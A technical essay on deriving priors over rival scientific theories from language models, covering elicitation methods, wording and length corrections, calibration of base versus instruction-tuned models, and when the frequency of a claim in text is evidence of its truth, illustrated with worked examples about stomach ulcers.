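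Even at face value, the results justify only modest odds. If the top-ranked hypothesis has a 33% chance of being the published one and the other 15 share the remaining 67% equally, its odds against any single rival are 7.4 to 1, or 2.9 bits. The summed surprisals of two paragraph-length hypotheses can easily differ by dozens of bits. Anyone who used that difference directly as the log odds would claim far more confidence than this test supports.

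### Asking for a probability

In the true-or-false method, the builder asks the model whether a claim is true or false and reads the probabilities it assigns to "True" and "False" as the next token. If "True" gets 30%, "False" gets 50% and other words get the rest, the elicited belief is 30/80, or 37.5%. Dividing by the total for the two words corrects for how often the model starts its answer with some other word. The method doesn't need the probability of a whole text, so it works with any service that reveals the probabilities of both words.

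Asking a model to state a probability requires only its text output. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) ask for the probability that the answer to a question is "Yes", given as "exactly one decimal number between 0 and 1".

The builder can also ask the model many times whether the claim is true and take the share of "true" answers, as AutoDiscovery does. If the model answers immediately in one word, this share approaches the figure from the true-or-false method, so it can be used to estimate that figure when the provider doesn't reveal the probabilities. The estimate depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are. At a temperature of 1, the model draws words at their actual probabilities, and lower settings make the likely words even more likely. An 80% share of "true" at a temperature of 1 becomes 88% at 0.7 and 100% at zero. If the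 model reasons before answering, the share averages over the different lines of reasoning it might follow.

Estimating a small prior takes many samples. If the model would call a claim true 20% of the time, there is an 11% chance that ten samples will contain no "true" answers, which would give the claim a prior of zero. AutoDiscovery's formula avoids zeros, but it turns 0 out of 10 into 1 out of 12, or 8.3%, which is much too high for a claim that the model would call true once in 1,000 tries. Distinguishing a prior of 0.1% from one of 1% takes at least hundreds of samples.

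### Whether the answers fit together

Probabilities have to obey certain rules, and a model's answers may not. Filbry and colleagues tested three rules on questions about future events, with ten sets of questions for each:

- Normalisation: the probabilities of a claim and its negation add up to 100%.
- Monotonicity: a narrower claim is never more probable than a broader one that includes it.
- Extensionality: two wordings of the same claim get the same probability.

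With each question in a separate chat, almost every combination of model and rule had violations in more than half of the sets. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 35% chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan by a certain date and an 88% chance that it would not. Someone who bought bets on both outcomes at those prices would pay 1.23 to receive 1. The same model gave a 60% chance that Russia would control at least 70% of the Donbass region and an 80% chance that it would control at least 75%. It put the chance of at least 1,000 deaths in a conflict between India and Pakistan at 3%, but at 10% when the question was worded as whether the toll would "reach four figures".

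These inconsistencies mean that rewording a question can shift a prior about as much as the 2.1 bits of evidence that BrainBench suggests a model's preference provides. For the Taiwan question, someone building a prior could take 35% from the first answer or 12% from the second, and the odds differ by a factor of 3.9, or 2 bits. For the India–Pakistan question, the difference is 1.8 bits.

The violation rates probably exaggerate the problem. Filbry and colleagues counted any deviation, however small, and each monotonicity set had six thresholds, which gave the model 15 chances to violate monotonicity. They also used a temperature of 0.7, at which a model can give different answers to the same question.

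When the researchers asked the related questions in the same chat, violations fell sharply, to 10% of the sets for Gemini 2.5 Pro and one set in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. A builder should therefore ask about all the rival theories in one chat. But the probabilities aren't necessarily more accurate. A model that has just given a theory 35% can give its negation 65% to match, even if 35% was a poor estimate. Asking the questions in a different order in a second chat would show how much the probabilities depend on the first answer.

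The questions were forecasts, but the same rules apply to theories. "A bacterium causes ulcers" must be at least as probable as "*Helicobacter pylori* causes ulcers", since *H. pylori* is a bacterium. If the candidate theories are mutually exclusive and cover every possibility, their priors must add to 100%. Dividing each answer by the total ensures this, but the builder still won't know which answer was wrong.

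### Iterated elicitation

Any facts in a prompt affect the answer, so a model's answer to a question is closer to a posterior than a prior. Iterated elicitation is meant to recover the prior by using each answer to generate the next question. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) adapts the method from experiments on people. In one example, the model predicts that a 20-year-old man will live to 65. The program draws a random age between 1 and 65, gets 51, and prompts the model to predict the lifespan of a 51-year-old man. The model predicts 78, the program draws an age between 1 and 78, and so on. After enough rounds, the starting age no longer affects the answers, and the answers from many chains follow the model's prior for male lifespans.

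This works if each answer h′ is a random draw from the model's posterior given the data d in the prompt, and the program draws the data from the likelihood p(d | h) for the previous answer h. Once the answers follow the prior p(h), another round leaves their distribution unchanged:

Σ_d Σ_h p(h) p(d | h) p(h′ | d) = Σ_d p(d) p(h′ | d) = p(h′)

Statisticians call this procedure Gibbs sampling. It needs only text answers, but the builder has to supply the likelihood.

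Zhu and Griffiths ran 100 chains of 12 rounds with GPT-4 for each quantity. By their test, the chains settled after between one round (for coin flips) and eleven (for films' box-office takings). The resulting priors broadly resembled people's, though they were often less spread out. For the reigns of Egyptian pharaohs, which people tend to overestimate, GPT-4's prior was more accurate. In a task about how strongly a protein affects a gene, predictions from the elicited prior correlated only slightly better with GPT-4's other judgments than predictions from a flat prior did. The correlations were 0.86 for the elicited prior and 0.85 for the flat one when the protein promoted the gene's activity, and 0.79 and 0.72 when it suppressed it. For suppression, however, the elicited prior had the larger average error.

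These quantities are all numbers, but the method could in principle work for theories. Suppose the model's prior for the bacterial theory is 10%, and a test comes out positive 90% of the time if that theory is true and 10% of the time if the acid theory is true. The builder shows the model a result, asks which theory is right, simulates a new result from the theory it names, and asks again. If the model updates correctly, the share of chains in which it names the bacterial theory settles at 10%. If it updates too strongly, treating evidence that favours one theory by a factor of 9 as if the factor were 81, the share settles at 32%. If it updates too weakly, using a factor of 3, the share settles at 7%.

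Such errors are likely when a model answers without reasoning first, as Zhu and Griffiths had GPT-4 do. Filbry and colleagues asked Gemma 4 31B to identify an invented protein from one measurement, with equal priors and the necessary formulas in the prompt. Without reasoning, it gave the leading candidate 64% when the correct posterior was 97%, but it got the right answer when allowed to reason. The method also needs random draws from the posterior, so the chain could still fail if a reasoning model always named the most probable theory.

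The coin-flip chains can produce what looks like a prior even from a model that has none. In each round, GPT-4 saw ten simulated flips and estimated the probability of heads, which was then used to simulate the next ten. The estimates drifted towards 0% and 100%. Zhu and Griffiths interpret this as GPT-4's prior, since people's answers follow a similar pattern. But a model that only repeated the proportion it had just seen would drift to the same extremes, because ten flips eventually come up all heads or all tails, and every later flip is then the same. A builder can check for this by running the same chains with a simple program that repeats the proportions and comparing the results.

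Estimating the probability of a rare theory takes many chains, just as it takes many samples. Running 100 chains for 12 rounds takes 1,200 questions, and a theory with a prior of 0.1% would still probably not be the final answer of any chain.

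## Removing the effects of wording and length

People can word a theory in many ways, and a language model has to divide the theory's probability among them. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) names this effect and gives the example of a question about the most populous nation in North America. GPT-3 gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but it gives "U.S. of A." a lower probability than "Canada".

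The same thing can happen to a theory. Suppose a model asked about ulcers would give the bacterial theory 50% of the time, spread evenly over ten wordings, and would answer "excess acid" 20% of the time (these numbers are invented). The bacterial theory is 2.5 times as probable, but a builder who scores one wording of each compares 5% with 20% and gets odds of 4 to 1 for acid. This tenfold error shifts the odds as much as one of the experiments in the ulcer example. Splitting can also favor a true theory. If the competing error takes many forms, the true theory may be more probable than each form without being more probable than all of them together.

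### Adding up the wordings

The direct remedy is to sum over paraphrases:

P(theory | question) = P(wording 1 | question) + P(wording 2 | question) + …

Summing the probabilities of the wordings on the list removes the competition among them. But Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) point out in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* that the full list is usually unknown. Sampling many answers and grouping them by meaning avoids the need for a full list, although the grouping is noisy.

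Wiegreffe and colleagues also worked out when the missing wordings can't matter. The top answer stays on top if

1 − (total probability of the listed answers) < P(top answer) − P(second answer)

If a model gives one answer a probability of 55% and another 35%, only 10% is left over. Even if all of that belonged to rewordings of the second answer, its total would be 45%, and the first would still rank higher. For theories written as whole sentences, the leftover probability is almost never smaller than the gap between the top two, because any particular sentence has a tiny probability. Listing the candidate answers in the prompt helps. When the prompt also included two solved examples, competition between wordings could have changed at most 5% of instruction-tuned models' answers. But listing the options lowered accuracy for some models trained only to predict text.

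Paraphrases also have to make the same claim. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) examines how language models change the certainty of a text when they rephrase it, for example by turning evidence that X may cause Y into a conclusion that X causes Y. The weaker claim should have the higher probability, so adding their probabilities mixes two theories.

What the sum leaves in place is how often people state the theory at all.

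### Length

Averaging per token offsets the probability that a statement loses with each extra word, but it can overcorrect. In the earlier ulcer example, the bacterial theory averaged 7.5 bits per token and the acid theory 5. Suppose "Bacteria cause ulcers" is extended with "in the lining of the stomach", and these six predictable words add 7 bits in all. The bacterial theory's total rises from 30 to 37 bits, so it falls further behind the acid theory on the summed score. But its average drops to 3.7 bits, which puts it ahead, even though the claim about stomach ulcers hasn't changed.

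*LBR* (2026), a study of language models that recommend products, also found that dividing by length can inflate the scores of long items, because it treats every token as equally informative. *Beyond Metrics* (2024) explains that two models can give every string the same probability but have different per-token averages if they split text into tokens differently. Dividing by the number of bytes avoids this difference.

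*OLMES* (2024) compared several corrections across 15 models and found that the best one varied from task to task. On the short statements that Srey and colleagues used, dividing by length made no difference to how well true statements were picked out. The score was 0.644 either way, averaged over the eight languages, where 0.5 is guessing. Writing the rival theories at about the same length is the safest approach.

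### Style and the Chronologic benchmark

Equal length isn't enough if the theories are written in different styles. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can represent English-language writing from 1831 to 1930. It used 866 questions written for the study, each with an answer taken from a text of the period and three to seven alternatives that were wrong or didn't fit it. The answer with the highest per-token score counted as the model's choice. Random guessing would be right 12.5% to 25% of the time.

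| Model | Missing sentences and phrases | Passages in a given voice | Knowledge and inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie 1930 13B (text before 1930) | 39.5% | 24.9% | 44.0% |
| Talkie web 13B (web text) | 18.2% | 13.6% | 34.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 10.8% | 8.8% | 38.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.6% | 9.5% | 37.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, tuned on period text | 36.2% | 14.9% | 34.4% |

The Qwen models, which learned mostly from recent text, did worse than guessing in the first two columns. Underwood and colleagues explain that those answers are long enough for style to decide the score, so the models give modern prose a higher probability than the genuine period text. The last two rows support this explanation: further training on 119 books from 1875 to 1924 quadrupled the small model's score on missing text, while its score for knowledge and inference fell slightly. It had evidently learned the style of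 the period more than the facts.

Results for the wrong answers also suggest that wording matters. On the harder questions, alternatives written by language models beat the historical answer 55% of the time, but alternatives that negated it, and so kept most of its wording, won only 17% of the time. Some models may have especially favored the machine-written alternatives because similar models wrote them. The benchmark also rewards answers for fitting a period, whether or not they are true.

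Comparing an old theory in its original prose with a new one in modern prose can distort a prior. Rewriting both in the same style reduces this problem, but it can also alter the theory. An 1888 textbook describes the ventricular stroke as "the real cause" of blood flow, while the heart's contraction and relaxation are the "primary driver" in a modern model. Underwood and colleagues note that the old phrase implies a single cause and the new one does not.

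### Dividing by the text's probability without the question

Holtzman and colleagues' own remedy is domain-conditional pointwise mutual information:

score = log₂ P(wording | question) − log₂ P(wording | neutral prompt)

The neutral prompt is usually the end of the question, such as "because" for "The bar closed because". A rare phrase is improbable after both prompts, so its rarity largely cancels, as does much of the penalty for length.

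Holtzman and colleagues show why this should work by turning a sentence round. GPT-3 gave "it was 3 AM" a log-probability of about −16 as the reason a bar closed, and "it was 3:30AM" about −20. If those are natural logarithms, the second is 55 times less probable, though it is nearly the same reason. When they scored the bar's closing after each reason instead, both came to about −12, because the scored text was now identical. By Bayes' rule, the subtraction gives the same comparison without reversing anything:

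P(wording | question) / P(wording) = P(question | wording) / P(question)

This identity also reveals a problem with using the subtraction to build a prior. Rescaling these ratios to add up to one gives the probabilities the model would have if every theory's text had started out equally probable. The subtraction therefore removes the theory's own initial probability along with the phrase's. Wiegreffe and colleagues make the related point that answers which fit many questions get artificially low scores. "Stress" would score badly as a cause of ulcers partly because people also blame it for headaches and insomnia.

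Removing the head start sometimes lowers accuracy. With the largest GPT-3 model, the subtraction raised accuracy on hard school science questions from 40.2% to 45.5%, but lowered it on easy ones from 73.5% to 63.3%. Holtzman and colleagues suspect this is because the easy questions have stock answers, which are probable phrases anyway. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that the subtraction generally hurts models that do better when the prompt lists the answer options, so it probably helps newer models less.

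### From raw scores to corrected odds

Take "The cause of stomach ulcers is" as the question and "The cause is" as the neutral prompt, with three wordings of each theory and invented surprisals in bits:

| Wording | After the question | After the neutral prompt | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| excess acid | 8 | 14 | 6 |
| too much stomach acid | 9 | 16 | 7 |
| hypersecretion of gastric acid | 15 | 20 | 5 |
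| bacterial infection | 12 | 16 | 4 |
| a germ in the stomach | 13 | 16 | 3 |
| colonisation of the gastric mucosa by bacteria | 20 | 25 | 5 |

A builder who picks one wording of each theory could get very different answers depending on the wordings. Comparing "excess acid" with the wording in the last row gives a gap of 12 bits, or odds of 4096 to 1 in favor of acid. Comparing "hypersecretion of gastric acid" with "bacterial infection" gives odds of 8 to 1 in favor of bacteria.

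Adding the probabilities of the wordings gives 2⁻⁸ + 2⁻⁹ + 2⁻¹⁵ = 0.00589 for acid and 2⁻¹² + 2⁻¹³ + 2⁻²⁰ = 0.000367 for bacteria, so the odds are about 16 to 1 in favor of acid. For each theory, the longest wording contributes less than 1% of the total.

Averaging the drops instead removes the effect of the phrases' general popularity. The average drop is 6 bits for acid and 4 bits for bacteria. This 2-bit gap gives corrected odds of 4 to 1, or priors of 80% and 20%. Acid's lead shrinks because its wordings are also more probable after the neutral prompt. We can't tell from these numbers whether that is because the phrases are common or because acid causes a lot of things. If acid does cause a lot of things, 4 to 1 is too low.

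### Reporting the spread

The odds should come with a measure of how much they depend on the wording. If s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the scores over each theory's paraphrases, then

spread = √(s₁² + s₂²)

This is roughly how far the gap between the theories moves when someone swaps in another wording of each.

| Score | Gap between averages | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Surprisal after the question | 4.3 bits | 5.8 bits |
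| Drop in surprisal | 2.0 bits | 1.4 bits |

In the first row, the spread is larger than the gap, so another choice of words could easily reverse the order of the theories. A builder should then report the theories as unranked. In the second row, the order is fairly stable, but the odds range from even to 16 to 1 against the bacterial theory, depending on the pair of wordings. Both ends of that range are worth carrying through the analysis. After one experiment that favours the bacterial theory tenfold, its posterior is 91% starting from even odds and 38% starting from 16 to 1 against.

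More paraphrases give a better estimate of the average across wordings, but they don't reduce the spread or correct an error that all the wordings share.

### Asking for a verdict

Asking the model whether each theory is true or false removes the competition between answers and the direct penalty for length, because the possible answers are the same two words every time. But the theory's wording is still in the prompt and can affect the answer, and the model may be biased towards one of the two words whatever the claim.

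Contextual calibration deals with that lean. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, gave GPT-3 two film reviews labelled positive or negative, then "N/A" in place of a third. The model called it positive with a probability of 61.8%, when it should have had no preference. Their correction divides each answer's probability by its probability for the empty input. For a builder who wants probabilities, the last step is to rescale:

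corrected P(answer) ∝ P(answer | prompt with the claim) / P(answer | prompt with "N/A")

Suppose a model outputs "True" for "N/A" 60% of the time and for the bacterial theory 20% of the time. Dividing the theory's odds (1 to 4) by the odds for "N/A" (3 to 2) gives corrected odds of 1 to 6, or a probability of about 14%.

The method raised accuracy by up to 30 percentage points, but it depends on the empty input giving the model no reason to favour any answer. On one sentiment test, Zhao and colleagues got 69.1% accuracy with "the" as the empty input and 79.4% with "the man.", compared with 66.5% without the correction. *Batch Calibration* (2023) reports a worse case, from a task where the model judged whether a sentence answers a question. When both the question and the sentence were replaced with "N/A", the model was biased towards yes, apparently because the two strings matched, so the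 correction could add an error of its own. Despite its name, the method doesn't make answers given a 70% probability correct 70% of the time, which Zhao and colleagues say is a separate goal.

Srey and colleagues did measure that kind of calibration. The "True" against "False" method had an average gap of 0.21 between stated probability and actual frequency, compared with 0.12 for their own contrast between factual and non-factual descriptions. Their formula is

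log-odds of truth = log P(claim | "factual") − log P(claim | "non-factual") + prior log-odds

The last term depends on the share of such claims that are true, which the user has to supply. The paper assumed half, which suited its data. When the mix of true and false claims changed but the assumption stayed the same, the gap grew to as much as 0.4. Using the correct share brought it as low as 0.04. Most candidate theories in science are false, so anyone building a prior who leaves the term at zero, which assumes that half are true, will give nearly all of them too much probability.

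### How much paraphrasing moves real scores

On average, rewording a question changes a model's accuracy only a little. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) paraphrased questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and accuracy fell by 0.8 points for GPT-4o, 1.3 for GPT-3.5 and 2.6 for GPT-4.1. But answers that flip in opposite directions cancel out in an average, so the study also counts how often a model is right on every paraphrase. A prior is a probability for one claim, and a change in wording can shift that probability a lot, as it did for the India–Pakistan forecast that Filbry and colleagues reworded.

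*Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* tested models on problems with a known exact posterior. The estimates were largely stable under ordinary paraphrasing but changed with the order of the evidence. Before any correction, the uncertainty in the model's word probabilities was uncorrelated with the uncertainty in the exact posterior (−0.001). Grouping words by meaning and calibrating raised the correlation to 0.74.

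*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) measured the internal states of one model, Qwen2-7B, and found 17 times as much variance between right and wrong answers as between rewordings of the same answer. This result is little help in predicting how far a full paraphrase would change a probability, because the rewordings only added openers such as "Simply put" and the measurements were of internal states rather than probabilities.

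A builder can measure the effect of wording directly for the theories at hand. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) has a useful design for this. It compares full paraphrases of scientific claims with copies that differ by a single inserted word, and averages ten runs for each so that random variation isn't mistaken for an effect of wording.

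## Choosing between a base model and an instruction-tuned one

Base models and instruction-tuned models can both score text and answer questions, but they can give very different priors for the same theory. A base model's probabilities approximate the frequencies in its training text. Instruction tuning shifts probability towards the answers a developer wants and usually leaves less for other answers.

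### What each stage of training does

The first stage is the prediction training described earlier. Most developers then apply supervised fine-tuning, which continues prediction training on example answers. The model then imitates the source of those examples, which is often another language model.

The later training stages reward whole answers. Preference training adjusts the model towards answers that raters prefer, and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks rewards correct answers. Both encourage the behaviour in the earlier coin example, where someone rewarded for correct guesses always says "heads".

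Raters' tastes can concentrate the probabilities further. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, assume that a rating reflects an answer's quality plus α times its log probability under the base model, so a positive α means that raters like typical text. Developers usually penalise a model for moving away from its starting point. If β is the strength of that penalty, the best tuned model under these assumptions is

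P_tuned(answer) ∝ P_base(answer)^γ × exp(quality / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

For two answers of equal quality, the tuned model's odds are the base model's odds raised to the power γ. If the base model favours acid over the bacterium by 900 to 1 and γ is 2, the tuned model favours acid by 810,000 to 1. Overcoming those odds takes six experiments that each favour the bacterium by a factor of 10, instead of three.

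To test the assumption, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had marked equally correct. The raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful, with α estimated at 0.57 using one base model and 0.65 using another. These estimates aren't enough to calculate γ for a particular product, because β varies and the fit used log probabilities per token. The quality term can also count against an unorthodox theory, since raters who hold the accepted view will mark it as wrong.

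### Calibration before and after tuning

The best-known comparison is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). On part of a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, the base model's probabilities for options A to D closely matched how often each was correct. After tuning, they matched much less closely, although the two versions did about equally well on exams.

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, looked for better ways to get probabilities from tuned models. They compared two measures of confidence, the probability the model stated when asked and the share of ten sampled answers that agreed. The table gives the calibration error, which is a weighted average of the gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers. If a model is 90% confident in a group of answers and 70% of them are right, the gap for that group is 0.20.

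| Source of the probability | GPT-4, science questions | Claude 2, science questions | GPT-4, misconceptions | Claude 2, misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of ten samples | 0.219 | 0.181 | 0.445 | 0.409 |
| Stated, with one guess | 0.201 | 0.204 | 0.350 | 0.345 |
| Stated, with four guesses | 0.056 | 0.048 | 0.198 | 0.274 |

Most of the improvement came from asking for four guesses with a probability for each. That is a reason to ask about all the rival theories together, which Filbry and colleagues found also makes the answers more consistent. The errors remained large on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

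These models are old, but newer work also finds this difference between base and tuned models and offers an explanation. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, tested models with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters on four sets of questions. They sampled many answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and compared the share of answers in the largest group with how often that group's answer was right. Base models were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Tuned models were not reliably calibrated, and neither were base models that reasoned before answering.

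Nakkiran and colleagues start their explanation with a model that is 70% confident on questions where it is right 60% of the time. It could predict the text better by shifting some probability away from the answers it rates most likely, and prediction training should find such a simple improvement. But the model can only make that shift if it can estimate, before writing anything, how likely it is to arrive at each answer. Reasoning makes that estimate harder because the answer depends on steps the model hasn't written yet. They prove only parts of this argument, though the experiments fit it.

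The result concerns only the probability of the top answer, whereas a prior also depends on the small probabilities of unpopular theories. Training can also only calibrate a model to the answers in its text, which are nearly always true for trivia but may be false for a disputed theory. If 90% of the texts about ulcers attribute them to acid, a model that gives acid a 90% probability is perfectly calibrated to the text but may still be wrong about the cause.

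### Models that reason before answering

Once a model has written out its reasoning, the probability of its final answer becomes less informative. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) measured this in models that answer questions about images. Reasoning worsened the calibration of the answer's probability in most tests, in one case raising the calibration error from 0.047 to 0.200. But the share of repeated samples that gave the same answer became better calibrated in all 16 comparisons. This is probably because the written reasoning almost determines the answer that follows it, while each new sample can reason differently. The error in the sampled share sometimes remained large despite improving. For one small model on visual maths problems, it fell from 0.521 to 0.268.

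Calibration also depends on the type of question. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found only minor differences between instruction-tuned and reasoning models on short factual questions, perhaps because these need little reasoning. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) asked models to fill gaps in proofs and rate their confidence. At the highest confidence level, the calibration error was 0.008 for GPT-5.2, 0.05 for Claude 4.5 Opus and 0.12 for Gemini 3.1. The paper infers that the best-calibrated models had extra training that tied confidence to correctness. If so, their calibration may not extend to theories, because nobody can mark a disputed theory right or wrong during training.

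Training a model to state its confidence can also leave it with too few distinct values. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) examined three reinforcement learning methods that account for confidence, and with all three, stated confidence clustered heavily at a few high values. Starting from a model already fine-tuned for calibration reduced the clustering. With one of the methods, this raised the correlation between confidence and accuracy across tasks from 0.619 to 0.976 in mathematics, but only from 0.548 to 0.643 in general reasoning. Clustered values are nearly useless as a prior because they barely separate rival theories. If a model gives one theory 90% and its rival 95%, rescaling them to add up to 100% gives odds of only 1.06 to 1 in the rival's favor.

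### Lost variety

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) traces how Olmo 3, whose developers published the model at every stage, lost variety during tuning. The researchers generated 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives each stage's effect as a percentage of the base model's variety.

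| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons first) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The Think version learned from reasoning written by just two other models, which may explain why it lost so much variety early on. Turning off its reasoning didn't restore that variety. RL-Zero preserved variety, but perhaps partly because its training changed the model little. On a school maths test, its variants got 49–61% right at the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think.

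Some of the lost variety came from wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 38% of the drop remained on a coding test and 83% on a test of following instructions. Someone building a prior over untested theories can't filter out mistakes this way, because they can't tell a false theory from an unpopular true one until the data come in.

Using several models may not restore the variety. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had 25 models each give 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests, and measured how similar the answers were in meaning. A model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for randomly paired answers. Jiang and colleagues leave open whether tuning, shared training text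 or something else is responsible.

The random pairs exaggerate the effect because they mostly answer different requests. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) compared answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request. These pairs had a median similarity of about 0.7, and 20–32% of them exceeded 0.8. The original study's pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so a smaller effect remains. When asked for a metaphor about time, 43 of the original models mentioned a river in 90% of their answers and a thief, the next most common comparison, in 4.5%. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, and without human answers to the same requests, no one can tell whether the models' answers are less varied than people's. Still, if five tuned models all give acid as the cause, a builder shouldn't count their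 answers as five independent opinions.

### Getting unusual theories out of a tuned model

Sharpening can leave a model almost never producing an unusual theory. In the earlier example, with 900 answers of "acid", 99 of "stress" and one of "a bacterium", 1,024 tries had a 64% chance of producing the bacterial theory at least once. If tuning squares those probabilities and rescales them, the theory's probability falls to about one in 820,000, and the chance of seeing it in 1,024 tries falls to about one in 800.

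Raising the temperature may not stop an instruction-tuned model from heavily favouring one option. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested tuned models on choices among options that should have been equally likely. The models gave the same option more than 94% of the time, and on some tasks the top option's odds over another exceeded a million to one. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 would still leave odds of about 1,100 to 1. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, found that tuned models asked for a random number favoured 7, and that models with better scores on common benchmarks tended to do worse at such tasks.

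A tuned model may be better at describing a range of answers than at sampling from it. Zhang and colleagues propose a prompt that asks for five answers and their probabilities, drawn either from the full distribution or from answers with probabilities below 10%. On a poetry task, a tuned 70-billion-parameter model kept 67% of its base model's variety with this prompt and 24% with an ordinary one. When the researchers asked Claude 4 Sonnet for US states, its stated probabilities closely matched how often each state appeared in a large collection of training text, whereas ordinary prompting kept producing California and Texas.

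Recovering the frequencies of the training text helps with proposing theories, but the stated probabilities aren't a good prior because they reflect how often people write about each theory.

A simpler request may work just as well. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), GPT-4o reached 92.8% coverage after 100 answers when simply asked for all the answers it could give, compared with 77.6% with the original prompt from Zhang and colleagues. Most of that gap came from where the instructions were placed, since moving the simpler request into the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions, cut its coverage to 76.3%.

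Asking for originality has a more limited effect. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked models for startling metaphors or told them to avoid the obvious one, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of classifiable answers, but the number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly. A builder should check whether such a prompt adds new theories or only redistributes answers among familiar ones.

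### Which model to draw from and which to weight with

A base model continues a document. "The cause of stomach ulcers is" could come from a textbook, a quiz or an advertisement for antacids, and each makes different answers probable. The builder has to supply enough context to make a serious scientific answer the likely continuation. An instruction-tuned model treats the prompt as a question to answer, and may repeat fewer popular errors. OpenAI reports that the GPT-4 base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA but improved greatly after tuning.

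The tuned model's answer also reflects what its developer chose to reward. OpenAI, for instance, combined human preferences with automated graders that followed written rules. It acknowledges that tuning can cause excessive hedging, so a probability of 50% may reflect a rule about tone. Tuning can also introduce a political slant, which should be tested for separately.

The base model's main advantage for drawing theories is that it still produces rare ideas. If the system discards repeats, the popularity of the acid theory only means that more draws are needed. But a base model also makes more mistakes, so much of its extra variety could be lost in a system that, like *Large Language Bayes*, discards programs that don't run. A tuned model is better at writing working code and can list many candidates in one answer. A practical arrangement is to ask the tuned model for a long list, add ideas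 sampled from the base model, and have the tuned model turn them all into programs.

The evidence favours a base model if the prior weights theories by how often the model generates them. A tuned model's frequencies can turn a slight preference into near certainty, and the prior would then contain that error. A tuned model is the better starting point if the prior comes from asking the model how probable each theory is. The builder should ask about all the rival theories together, repeat the question if the model reasons before answering, and check the model's calibration on settled questions from the same field.

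Many commercial services offer only tuned models, so a builder may have no choice. Where both versions of a model are available, a builder can score the same theories with each and compare the odds. If acid leads by 10 bits under the base model and by 20 under the tuned one, tuning has added 10 bits to its lead, and it would take about three experiments, each favouring the rival theory by ten to one, to cancel that addition.

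## Checking whether often-repeated claims are true ones

Base models and tuned models both learn from what people have written, so a theory that appears in many texts starts with a higher probability in both. That higher probability is justified only if people write down true theories more often than false ones.

### When frequency is evidence of truth

The number of texts asserting a claim is evidence for it under three conditions. The writers must be right more often than chance, they must reach their conclusions at least partly independently, and those who hold the true view must be as willing to write it down as those who hold the false one.

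Suppose 500 texts say that acid causes stomach ulcers and five say that a bacterium does (these numbers are invented, like those in the earlier examples). An independent inquiry gets the right answer 60% of the time, so each one multiplies the odds for its conclusion by 60/40, or 1.5, which is 0.58 bits. The five bacterium texts report five separate inquiries. If the two theories start at even odds, the result depends on where the 500 acid texts came from:

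| Origin of the 500 acid texts | Independent observations for acid | Bits in favour of acid |
|---|---|---|
| 500 separate inquiries | 500 | 290 |
| Ten studies, widely copied | 10 | 2.9 |
| One study, widely copied | 1 | −2.3 |
| Antacid makers who would write it anyway | 0 | −2.9 |

If all 500 acid texts copy one study, they count as one observation against the five bacterium texts, so the odds are 5 to 1 for the bacterium. But a base model that has learned the frequencies perfectly gives odds of 100 to 1 for acid, or 6.6 bits, in every row, because the text is the same in all of them.

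Most copying is only partial. If any two writers' conclusions have a correlation of ρ, then n texts carry roughly as much information as this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between texts is 0.1, 500 texts provide as much evidence as 9.8 independent ones, and 5,000 provide as much as 10. Once the writers have all read the same textbooks, more texts add almost no evidence. Deleting duplicate documents from the training data doesn't solve this, because 500 writers can describe the same study in their own words.

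Frequency is a poor measure of the evidence even when all three conditions hold. If 500 independent writers are each right 60% of the time, about 300 will assert the true theory and 200 the false one. A model that reproduces those frequencies gives the true theory odds of 1.5 to 1, or about 0.6 bits, but a margin of 100 independent writers provides about 58 bits of evidence. String probability therefore understates the evidence when texts are independent, though it overstates the evidence when they are copied.

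The third condition often fails because false claims can be more interesting than true ones. "We only use 10% of our brains" is a better story than "we use nearly all of our brains". Suppose 60 out of 100 doctors hold the true view of a disease and 40 hold a false but more exciting one. If each of the 60 writes one article and each of the 40 writes five, articles stating the false view will outnumber those stating the true one by 200 to 60, even though the doctors are right more often than chance.

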